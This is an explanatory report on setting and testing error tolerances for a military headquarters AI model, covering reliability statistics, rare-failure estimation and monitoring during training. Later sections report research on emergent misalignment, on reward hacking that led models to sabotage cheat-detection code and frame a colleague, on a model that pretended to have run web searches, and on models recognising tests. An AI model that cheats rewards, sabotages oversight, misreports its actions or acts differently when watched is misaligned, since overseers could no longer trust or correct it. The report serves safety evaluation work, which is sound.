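A headquarters can turn a tolerance into a requirement for the model with some simple arithmetic. Here an error means a recommendation that would cause a harmful action if someone carried it out. The expected number of harmful actions in a month is the number of recommendations, multiplied by the model's error rate, multiplied by the share of errors that human review misses. If that product must not exceed the acceptable number, then:

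**maximum error rate = acceptable harmful actions per period ÷ (decisions per period × share of errors that review misses)**

Suppose the model makes 10,000 recommendations a month and the authority accepts 0.1 harmful actions a month, or one every ten months. If the officers who review the recommendations catch 90% of the dangerous ones, they miss 10%. The maximum rate of dangerous recommendations is then 0.1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.1), or 1 in 10,000. At that rate the model makes one dangerous recommendation a month, and the officers miss one in ten of these.

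If review catches only 50%, the model has to be five times as reliable. The table shows how the requirement changes with the workload and the quality of review, while the budget stays at 0.1 harmful actions a month:

| Recommendations a month | Errors that review catches | Maximum error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 1 in 100,000 |
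| 50,000 | 50% | 1 in 250,000 |

The last row shows a headquarters working faster, producing five times as many recommendations without adding reviewers. Its officers may also catch fewer errors. In this example, the higher volume and weaker review together make the requirement 25 times as strict, so the model could exceed its tolerance without changing.

The share of errors that review misses also depends on the kind of error. Officers may catch nearly every recommendation that names the wrong town but almost none that rest on an outdated database entry, because they check recommendations against the same database. Automation bias can also raise the share as staff come to trust the model. A single catch rate of 90% from a training exercise is therefore likely to be optimistic.

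Surprising advice uses up the budget quickly. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 monthly recommendations are so unusual that review cannot tell the good ones from the bad, and the authority reserves half of the budget for them. The model may then be wrong in no more than 1 in 2,000 of these unusual cases. For the other 9,900, the maximum error rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000, so the ordinary advice must become twice as reliable to make room for 1% of the recommendations. This may be worthwhile if the unusual plans win battles, but the case for allowing them needs to account for the stricter limit on ordinary advice.

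To use the formula, the authority needs to know the model's real error rate and the share of errors that review misses. Measuring these can take a very large number of tests. Records from actual use would help. The Arms Control Association reports that a draft US defence bill, which a Senate committee finished in June 2026, would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An error that an officer catches is a near miss. The repository would not include errors that nobody noticed, so it would tend to make review look better than it is. The bill also gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

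### Severity and probability

The formula does not determine whether 0.1 harmful actions a month is a sensible budget. A commander who hears "0.1 a month" may not realise that this amounts to 1.2 expected harmful actions over a year, with about a 70% chance of at least one.

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, offers a way to classify such a risk, and Directive 3000.09 refers to it. The standard sorts hazards by severity and by probability over the life of the equipment. A catastrophic hazard can cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one can cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal hazard can cause an injury that costs someone a day's work, and anything less is negligible. The combination gives the level of risk:

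| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will happen several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to happen sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

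If the headquarters uses its model for five years, a budget of 0.1 harmful actions a month allows six in total. If each one kills somebody, the hazard is catastrophic and probable, so the risk is high. To make the hazard remote, the authority might allow a 10% chance of one harmful action over the five years. If review catches 90% of errors, the maximum error rate would then be about 1 in 600,000, one-sixtieth of the previous limit.

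The standard allows high risks if a more senior official accepts them. This fits Simpson's argument that responsibility for AI advice shifts from the commander who follows it to the people who approved the system. A commander who uses the model as instructed cannot check whether its error rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, but the official who approved it should have seen evidence about the rate.

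The table is hard to apply to learned software because the probability is so hard to establish. MIL-STD-882E warns that historical data cannot supply the probability that a software function of any kind will fail, so engineers instead combine severity with the amount of control the software has. A program that acts by itself requires more rigorous development and testing than one that only informs an operator. The headquarters model would fall into the less demanding group, but if officers nearly always follow its rankings, it has more influence than that classification reflects.

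### Advice, targeting and nuclear warning

The top category of the matrix, "catastrophic", includes both a strike that kills one farmer and a false warning that starts a nuclear war. An authority that sets tolerances for different uses needs to separate such cases, and to consider whether anyone can undo an error and how much time there is to notice it.

| | Headquarters advice | Targeting | Nuclear warning |
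|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Often wasted effort or a missed threat, but deaths if the advice leads to a strike | Deaths of civilians or friendly forces | Up to millions of deaths |
| Reversibility | The commander can change the order until units act | None after the weapon hits | None after a nuclear weapon detonates |
| Time to intervene | Usually hours | Minutes or seconds | Minutes |

The same model can fall under different columns depending on what it recommends. When it advises the staff to watch a convoy for longer, an officer can reverse the decision at the next briefing. When it ranks a strike first and the convoy is about to reach a town, its advice is close to targeting. Trusilo argues that even unarmed systems need a defined risk tolerance, because their errors can lead to deaths in a conflict. It would make sense for the headquarters to set separate limits on unexpected behaviour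 for the two kinds of recommendation, with the stricter limit for strikes.

Nuclear forces follow a rule that strategists call "always/never". The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never detonate otherwise. These requirements conflict. A lock that stops a thief from using a weapon could also delay an authorised crew, and a procedure that makes launch faster leaves less time to discover a mistake.

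Engineers set numerical limits even for failures that must never happen. US design criteria from 1968 require that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. Nobody can test enough weapons to confirm these figures, so engineers give each weapon several independent physical barriers and calculate the chance that all of them will fail. The calculation works because they understand how each barrier fails, but nobody has a comparable understanding of a large neural network.

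A military warning system should always report a real attack and never report a false one. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. As with any monitor, a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make the system more likely to miss a real attack.

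The tolerance formula sets a strict limit here, even with generous assumptions. Suppose a learned warning system assesses 1,000 events a year, its crew catches 99% of false alarms, and the government accepts one mistaken launch in a million years. The system may then raise a false alarm in at most 1 in 10 million assessments, or one every 10,000 years, which is too rare for its service record ever to confirm.

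The Senate committee's draft bill would prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That would remove the most direct route from a model's error to a nuclear war. But the Arms Control Association notes that the bill does not ban AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would do. Under the prohibition on launch decisions, a learned system might still produce the warning that a president has only a few minutes to decide whether to believe.

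## How much testing a given tolerance requires

The headquarters model may make at most one dangerous recommendation in 10,000 if officers catch 90% of its errors. The authority needs evidence that the model meets this limit before approving it. The simplest approach is to run the model on many test cases and accept it only if it makes no dangerous recommendations.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose the model's true error rate is p, and the tests are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a model that breaks the limit to have little chance of passing them all. If they set that chance at 5%, then (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the number of tests:

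**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)**

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, a model must complete 29,956 tests without an error. A model whose error rate is at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, so a pass shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. When the limit p is small, the number of tests n is roughly 3 ÷ p, so a limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many tests.

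| Maximum error rate | Tests without a failure | Tests a day if a new model arrives every 30 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 600,000 | about 1.8 million | 60,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 1 million |

The limit of 1 in 600,000 would make a fatal error at the headquarters "remote" under the Pentagon's safety standard. The limit for the imagined nuclear warning system is 1 in 10 million.

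Computers can produce this many answers, but someone has to judge them. If an officer needs five minutes to decide whether a recommendation was dangerous, 29,956 tests take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Judging 100,000 answers a day would occupy over 1,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. Another AI model could do the judging, but *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* points out that the formula assumes the judge reports every failure. If the judge misses half of the dangerous recommendations, testers need twice as many tests.

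The test also rejects many models that meet the requirement. A model that errs once in 20,000 cases has half the error rate the headquarters allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would need an error rate of about 1 in 280,000. Testers can choose beforehand to allow one failure, but then they need about 47,400 tests.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

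*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

Reliability growth models can still require impractically long testing. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug, run it again, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

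Testing takes much less time when a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run it much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 16 months. The headquarters model is closer to this case than a flight control program is, because it makes 10,000 recommendations a month rather than ten a second. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, as it does for advice about a convoy.

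Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. If an observer has no earlier beliefs about a system, and it has run for a time t without failing, its chance of running for a further time s without failing is t ÷ (t + s). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another t. After one month without a failure, the headquarters would have only a one-in-twelve chance of another 11 months without one.

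Their data on a command and control system show how slowly debugging improves reliability. After 40 failures, each followed by a fix, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate. Total testing time had grown almost 12-fold, but the system was less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find.

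Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 each time it had to act.

The headquarters could follow this advice by improving its review. If officers caught 99% of dangerous recommendations instead of 90%, the model's limit would rise to 1 in 1,000 and its test would shrink to 2,995 cases. To check the officers, testers could plant 299 dangerous recommendations and require them to catch every one. Passing both tests would give at least 90% confidence that the model and the officers both meet their targets. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the model's own.

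### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly, the count restarts at zero after every update, because the formula applies to a system with one error rate and the new version may have a different one. Littlewood and Strigini make this argument even about ordinary bug fixes. A bad fix can do unlimited damage, so the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by it. Retraining a neural network or editing its system prompt can change its answer to any input. A team that judges 500 cases a day would need 60 days for the headquarters test, so it would never finish if a new model arrived every 30 days.

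Restarting testing from zero can also be wasteful. If the last version passed 30,000 tests and the contractor has since done a little fine-tuning on place names, the old results are surely some evidence about the new version. Bayesian inference can take them into account, because it starts from the assessor's beliefs and updates them as results arrive. But it normally requires a probability for every possible error rate, which few people can give honestly.

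Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then uses the probability distribution that fits those beliefs but gives the least support to the claim that the system is reliable, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

Suppose the headquarters' assessors are 80% sure, before testing the new version, that it errs at most once in 100,000 cases. They have no view on the other 20%, and they want to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. In the worst distribution that fits these beliefs, the 80% sits exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the 20% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable model is hardest to detect. Each test without a failure slightly raises the odds that the model is acceptable:

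**odds after n tests = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.99999 ÷ 0.9999)ⁿ**

Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 17,300 tests. The number depends heavily on where the assessors start:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Tests without a failure |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Someone who starts at 95% confidence needs no tests, so the initial confidence has to be justified. Old test results can justify it only if the new version is similar enough to the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new one is an improvement. If assessors are only 90% sure that the new version is no worse, there is a 10% chance that the old record is misleading, and more tests of the old version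 would not remove that chance.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios without failing since moving to new operating conditions. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84.4% to about 89.9%, where it levels off. Even a small remaining doubt can affect the overall failure probability more than the main claim does. In an example from Strigini (2025), someone is 90% sure that a failure probability is 1 in 10 million but fears that it may otherwise be 1 in 100, which makes the overall probability about 1 in 1,000.

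Assessors will find it hard to judge how sure they should be that an update is harmless. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed. They also calculated that, for someone who knows only that a developer has succeeded in all n previous attempts, the probability of another success is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten good updates in a row would therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next one is bad.

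OpenAI's records give some evidence on how often a new model behaves like the one before it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. A naive forecast that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall. But 11 of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and these are the changes an authority most needs to be warned about. The replayed conversations gave the better forecast for eight of them.

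Aviation partly avoids the problem by introducing aircraft gradually. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a regulator can ask for enough confidence to cover the first six months of a small fleet. The record from those months then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next period. An armed force could likewise give a new model to three headquarters before the other 97. However, this takes time, and a model replaced after 30 days never builds up much of a record.

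### Forecasting rare behaviour

Counting failures loses information about near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that each test query produces a specified behaviour, either by running the query many times or by reading the model's output probabilities. They find that many queries that look safe have a small chance of producing the behaviour.

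The method takes the ten queries with the highest probabilities and converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line forecasts the highest scores for a much larger number of queries.

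At the headquarters, the target behaviour might be ranking a strike first when nobody has identified the convoy. Suppose testers try 1,000 reports, and the worst has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance of producing this ranking, while the tenth worst has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, between the worst 1% of reports and the worst 0.1%. If it falls by a quarter again for each tenfold increase in the number of reports, it will be 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 reports and about 1.69 for the worst of 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%. A model that would probably not make this error in one pass through the 1,000 test reports could therefore meet a report in service that produces it about once in 50 runs.

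Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A tenfold error is large for the headquarters, since the true rate might be 1 in 3,000 when the forecast is 1 in 30,000. The method is therefore more useful for rejecting a model whose forecast is far above the limit than for approving one whose forecast is just below it.

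Small samples can also mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, ran a pilot with 2,000 prompts in which adding noise to a model's input seemed to make extremely toxic answers more prominent. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was 30 times smaller. The pilot had passed a standard statistical check, and it relied on the 100 most toxic answers in each condition, whereas Jones's line relies on ten points.

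Newer methods make a rare failure more common, measure how often it occurs, and use the result to calculate the original rate. In importance sampling, testers draw answers from an altered model that fails more often. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain dangerous answer, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shifted models' activations towards harmful answers, which let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

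*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method for estimating rare failure rates before and after fine-tuning. In one example, 2,000 runs of each version typically produced no failures, so testers could not tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. The researchers reversed the fine-tuning's effect on the model's output probabilities and continued in that direction until failures became common, then extrapolated back to estimate the failure rates of both versions. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 judged answers, whereas direct testing can require hundreds of thousands.

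This would save the headquarters a great deal of work, but the method needs the full output probabilities of both versions. The contractor has these, but staff who use a supplier's interface may not. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. It devotes more of the testing to answers whose openings look likely to lead to failure, though picking out those openings still requires access to the model's internal activity.

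All of these methods also require testers to define the failure in advance. They could measure how often the model drops the words "identity unconfirmed", but they would not discover kinds of error nobody had thought of. Reading replayed conversations can reveal such errors. Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Predicting how often this behaviour would occur was harder. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2.

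### Where the assumptions fail

The zero-failure formula assumes that testers draw cases with the same probabilities as in real use, which nobody can do for a war that has not happened. If 5% of wartime reports are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model gets 1% of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least 5 in 10,000, five times the headquarters' limit, even if it passed every test. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so tests in tidy staff English may poorly predict how the model handles hurried reports from the field.

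A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. The headquarters would therefore get more realistic tests by replaying its own past reports than by writing new ones, though peacetime reports would still leave out much of what happens in a war.

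An enemy who learns which input triggers a rare error can make that error common, and testing is unlikely to find the input first. If a camouflage pattern that makes the model mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher appears in one report in 10 million, a test with 30,000 cases will almost certainly miss it. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues do not cover this case because they exclude adversaries who adapt their queries to the model.

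Errors that can be triggered in this way may be common. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models many variants of simple mathematics problems. In one set, 82% of the errors made by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. A majority vote over many answers removed random slips but not errors like these. By concentrating on inputs that tended to cause failures, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to measure an error rate. An attacker with access to the same model could search for weak points in a similar way.

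Clustered errors also often make tests less independent than they look. Testers might reach 30,000 cases by writing 100 versions of each of 300 reports. If the model gets either all versions of a report right or all of them wrong, they have in effect run only 300 tests, and a perfect score shows an error rate below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors can include their doubts about independence and see how much those doubts reduce their confidence.

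The same problem affects experience gathered from many copies of a model. If 100 headquarters each use the model for a day, the force gets 100 days of evidence about errors that affect one headquarters at a time, but only one day of evidence about errors that affect all of them together, such as misreading a new enemy tactic that appears everywhere on the same morning. To show with 95% confidence that such days occur less than once in 1,000, the force would need 2,995 days without one, which is more than eight years with the same model, however many headquarters use it.

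## Testing a model repeatedly while it is trained

The tests described so far need a finished model. A contractor that trains the headquarters model can start testing sooner, because it can save a checkpoint after any of the many small steps in training. If a harmful habit appears between two checkpoints, the data or settings used in that stretch of training are probably the cause. A test of the finished model might reveal the same habit but would give little idea of where it came from.

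Before training starts, the contractor chooses behaviours to track, such as ranking a strike first when nobody has identified the convoy, and prepares a fixed set of test reports for each. During training, it saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, say, runs the same tests on each checkpoint with the same instructions, and plots how often each behaviour occurs. Training pauses if a rate crosses a threshold. The contractor sets these thresholds in advance, because a team that chooses them after seeing the results, perhaps with a delivery date approaching, can easily choose ones that the model hasn't crossed.

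*Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of this for a Polish language model. The team ran language benchmarks on checkpoints at set intervals, using separate computers so that training could continue. Falling scores typically meant that something was wrong with the data, and further training seldom reversed the decline, which is a good reason to pause early. The team also averaged the weights of high-scoring checkpoints to produce a better model. They tested these averages as well, because an averaged model may behave differently from all the checkpoints that went into it.

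A few hundred tests per checkpoint can reveal only fairly common behaviour. If the model does something in 1% of its answers, 300 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Repeating the headquarters' test of 30,000 cases at every checkpoint would take too long. The contractor can use checkpoint tests to notice changes in the model's behaviour, but the finished model still needs an acceptance test.

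That final test should use new reports. Suppose 20 checkpoints all make errors in 2% of cases, and the contractor tests each on 500 reports and picks the one with the fewest errors. By luck alone, the chosen checkpoint will typically show an error rate of about 1%.

### Alarms on loss and gradients

Developers also monitor numbers that training already produces. The loss measures how badly the network is doing at its training task, which in pretraining is predicting the next piece of text. The gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. Its size, called the gradient norm, measures how sensitive the loss on the current data is to small changes in the weights. A sharp jump in the loss or the gradient norm can mean that training is becoming unstable.

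*K2-V2* (2025), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on training a language model with 70 billion weights, describes an alarm with two thresholds. At every step, a program looks at the loss over a window of recent steps. It raises the alarm only if the lowest loss in the window is above one threshold and the highest is above a second, stricter one. The table uses invented numbers, with a window of five steps and thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5:

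| Loss over five steps | Lowest | Highest | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1.8, 2.9, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | No alarm, because the loss recovered at once |
| 2.1, 2.2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | No alarm, because the loss is high but steady |
| 2.3, 2.9, 2.7, 2.4, 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | Alarm |

The K2 team ran two versions of the alarm. One had a short window and low thresholds, and only messaged the engineers. The other had a longer window and stricter thresholds, and also restarted training automatically from the latest checkpoint. The team did not restart training for brief spikes, because these often corrected themselves and each restart uses computing time. Longer spikes sometimes harmed the model's later performance.

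Restarting from the latest checkpoint works best when the gap between checkpoints is much longer than the window. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an alarm at step 464,300 means training restarts from step 464,000. But if the window covers 500 steps, the loss was already high at step 463,801, so that checkpoint was saved after the problem began.

The meaning of a given reading also changes during training. Most of K2's loss spikes came in the first 40% of the run, and its gradient norm drifted upwards until about halfway and then fell. A fixed limit on the gradient norm could be too strict in the middle of such a run and too loose at the end. When analysing loss spikes, the K2 team instead compared each value with the median of recent values and counted it as a spike if it exceeded that median by more than five times the typical variation.

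Requiring a high reading to persist would also reduce false alarms in behavioural tests. If the contractor tracks 20 behaviours over 50 checkpoints, it makes 1,000 comparisons. With a false alarm rate of 1% per comparison, a harmless training run would produce about ten alarms. If the contractor pauses only when the same behaviour crosses its threshold at two checkpoints in a row, and the false alarms are independent, the expected number falls to about 0.1. However, a real problem would continue for one more checkpoint before anyone acts.

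### Why the loss can miss a change in behaviour

The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with the behaviour that matters. Suppose the headquarters model used to give the word "unconfirmed" a 90% probability where it belonged, and now gives it 10%. The loss on that word rises by about 2.2. Officers would notice that the caveat had almost disappeared, but if the word appears once in every 20,000 pieces of training text, the average loss rises by only 0.0001, which is too small to notice among its normal fluctuations.

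The loss can improve while behaviour gets worse. If the officers who wrote the example summaries tended to leave out caveats, a model that learns to leave them out predicts its training data better. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds a way to cheat gets a higher reward, so the rising reward curve can look like progress.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that had picked up broadly harmful behaviour from narrow fine-tuning. They varied the learning schedule for one such fine-tuning task, hoping to find runs that learned it equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example with a similar or lower training loss. At least for that task, the training loss did not help to separate good runs from bad ones.

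### Sudden changes and how to score them

Testing a model every 50 or 100 steps is useful only if its behaviour changes slowly enough for someone to react. A related, older dispute is about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and present in larger ones, and which nobody could have predicted by extending the trend. Scores on some arithmetic problems, for example, stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. The arithmetic tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was right, and a score that gave partial credit rose smoothly.

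Both papers mainly compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. Suppose a summary has to carry over ten facts from the patrol reports and passes only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the pass rate is the chance of getting one fact right, raised to the tenth power:

| Each fact correct | Whole summary correct |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% |
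| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy on single facts improves steadily down the table, while the pass rate stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. An officer cares about the pass rate, because a summary with one wrong grid reference can send a unit to the wrong village. But the contractor also needs the accuracy on single facts, because it gives earlier notice of changes in the pass rate.

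Harmful behaviour can seem to appear suddenly for a similar reason. Suppose the chance that the model ranks a strike first in one test case rises gradually from 45% to 55%. If testers always set the model to give its most probable answer, the measured rate will jump from 0% to 100%. Sampling many answers to each case, or reading the model's output probabilities, would show the gradual change.

Some changes happen too fast for the testing schedule to catch, whichever score is used. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a cheat only after the model has tried it, but the cheat can then quickly become common. If a model cheats in 1 answer in 1,000, and each training step raises the odds of cheating by 20%, it will cheat in about 9% of answers after 25 steps and 90% after 50. If a contractor tested this model every 100 steps, it would go from almost never cheating to almost always cheating between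 two tests.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment became known in 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Nature*, describe the original experiment and several later ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told some users that AI should enslave humans, and it gave violent or illegal advice in reply to harmless questions. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

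In two of the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not develop the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. At the headquarters, fine-tuning on summaries that leave out doubts without saying so might do more damage than fine-tuning on summaries where the instructions ask for doubts to be left out, though nobody has tested this.

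To find out when the change happens, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, some on secure code and some on insecure code, and tested them every ten steps. They asked the models open questions and also measured the log-probability of misaligned answers, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to them. This can reveal a trend long before a misaligned answer appears. For instance, a rise from −20 to −15 makes an answer 150 times more likely, but its probability only goes from about 2 in a billion to 3 in 10 million, so a tester who sampled 1,000 answers would almost certainly not see it.

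At first the log-probabilities changed quickly in both the models trained on insecure code and the harmless group. After about 40 steps the two groups diverged. The models trained on insecure code became steadily more likely to give misaligned answers, while the others levelled off or improved. An alarm triggered by any early change would have stopped the harmless runs too, so a contractor would benefit from training a comparison model on data it trusts. The insecure models were also still getting better at their task after step 40, and the researchers conclude that stopping training early would not be a simple remedy.

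The choice of test questions can hide the effect. Some models showed it only when asked to answer in computer code, like the answers in their training data. Others misbehaved only if the user's message contained a trigger word. The contractor should therefore write some of its test reports in the same format as the fine-tuning data. A fixed test set would still miss any trigger word it didn't contain.

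### Cheating in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task it was supposed to encourage. In a programming exercise, for example, a model might end the program with a "success" signal before the tests have run. A 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether learning to cheat this way leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. They gave a model information about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through extra training on invented documents, and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training. Its scores for unrelated misconduct rose sharply at about the time it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

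A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), cites evidence that reward hacking is "highly generalizable". A replication with public models gave less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems that left room for three cheats. With hints in the instructions, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. With knowledge from about 70,000 invented documents alone, only the Olmo models did. The team then gave the models six tests of misconduct, including one that offers a chance to frame a colleague. The table shows the Olmo models trained on the documents, each in two runs that differed only in their random starting point:

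| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---:|---:|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

A low average can hide a high rate of one harmful behaviour. In the first run, the 7B model framed a colleague in 65% of cases but scored no higher than 5.5% on any other test. It would have met a 15% limit on the average, so each behaviour needs its own limit. The two runs also gave different results, so a good result from one training run cannot be assumed to hold for the next, even if the contractor uses the same data and settings.

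Some of the misconduct had causes other than the cheating. Two of the four models became significantly more misaligned after reading the documents, before reinforcement learning began, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not observed in their model. The 7B model also drifted slightly towards misconduct in a comparison run where cheating was impossible. Without the comparison run and the test before reinforcement learning, the researchers could have blamed all the misconduct on the cheating.

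Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint in only one run. For the others, they picked a checkpoint just after cheating had peaked, so their results are little help in estimating how much warning a developer would get. But they found that bad behaviour can fade and return. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to almost nothing, and the model then learned to cheat again, more reliably than before. A single worrying rate dropping back to zero is therefore not enough reason to resume training at full speed.

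*Countdown-Code* reports that models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating, and that the behaviour resurfaced and grew during later reinforcement learning. In a fine-tuning set of 3,000 headquarters summaries, 1% is 30, few enough for a contractor to overlook.

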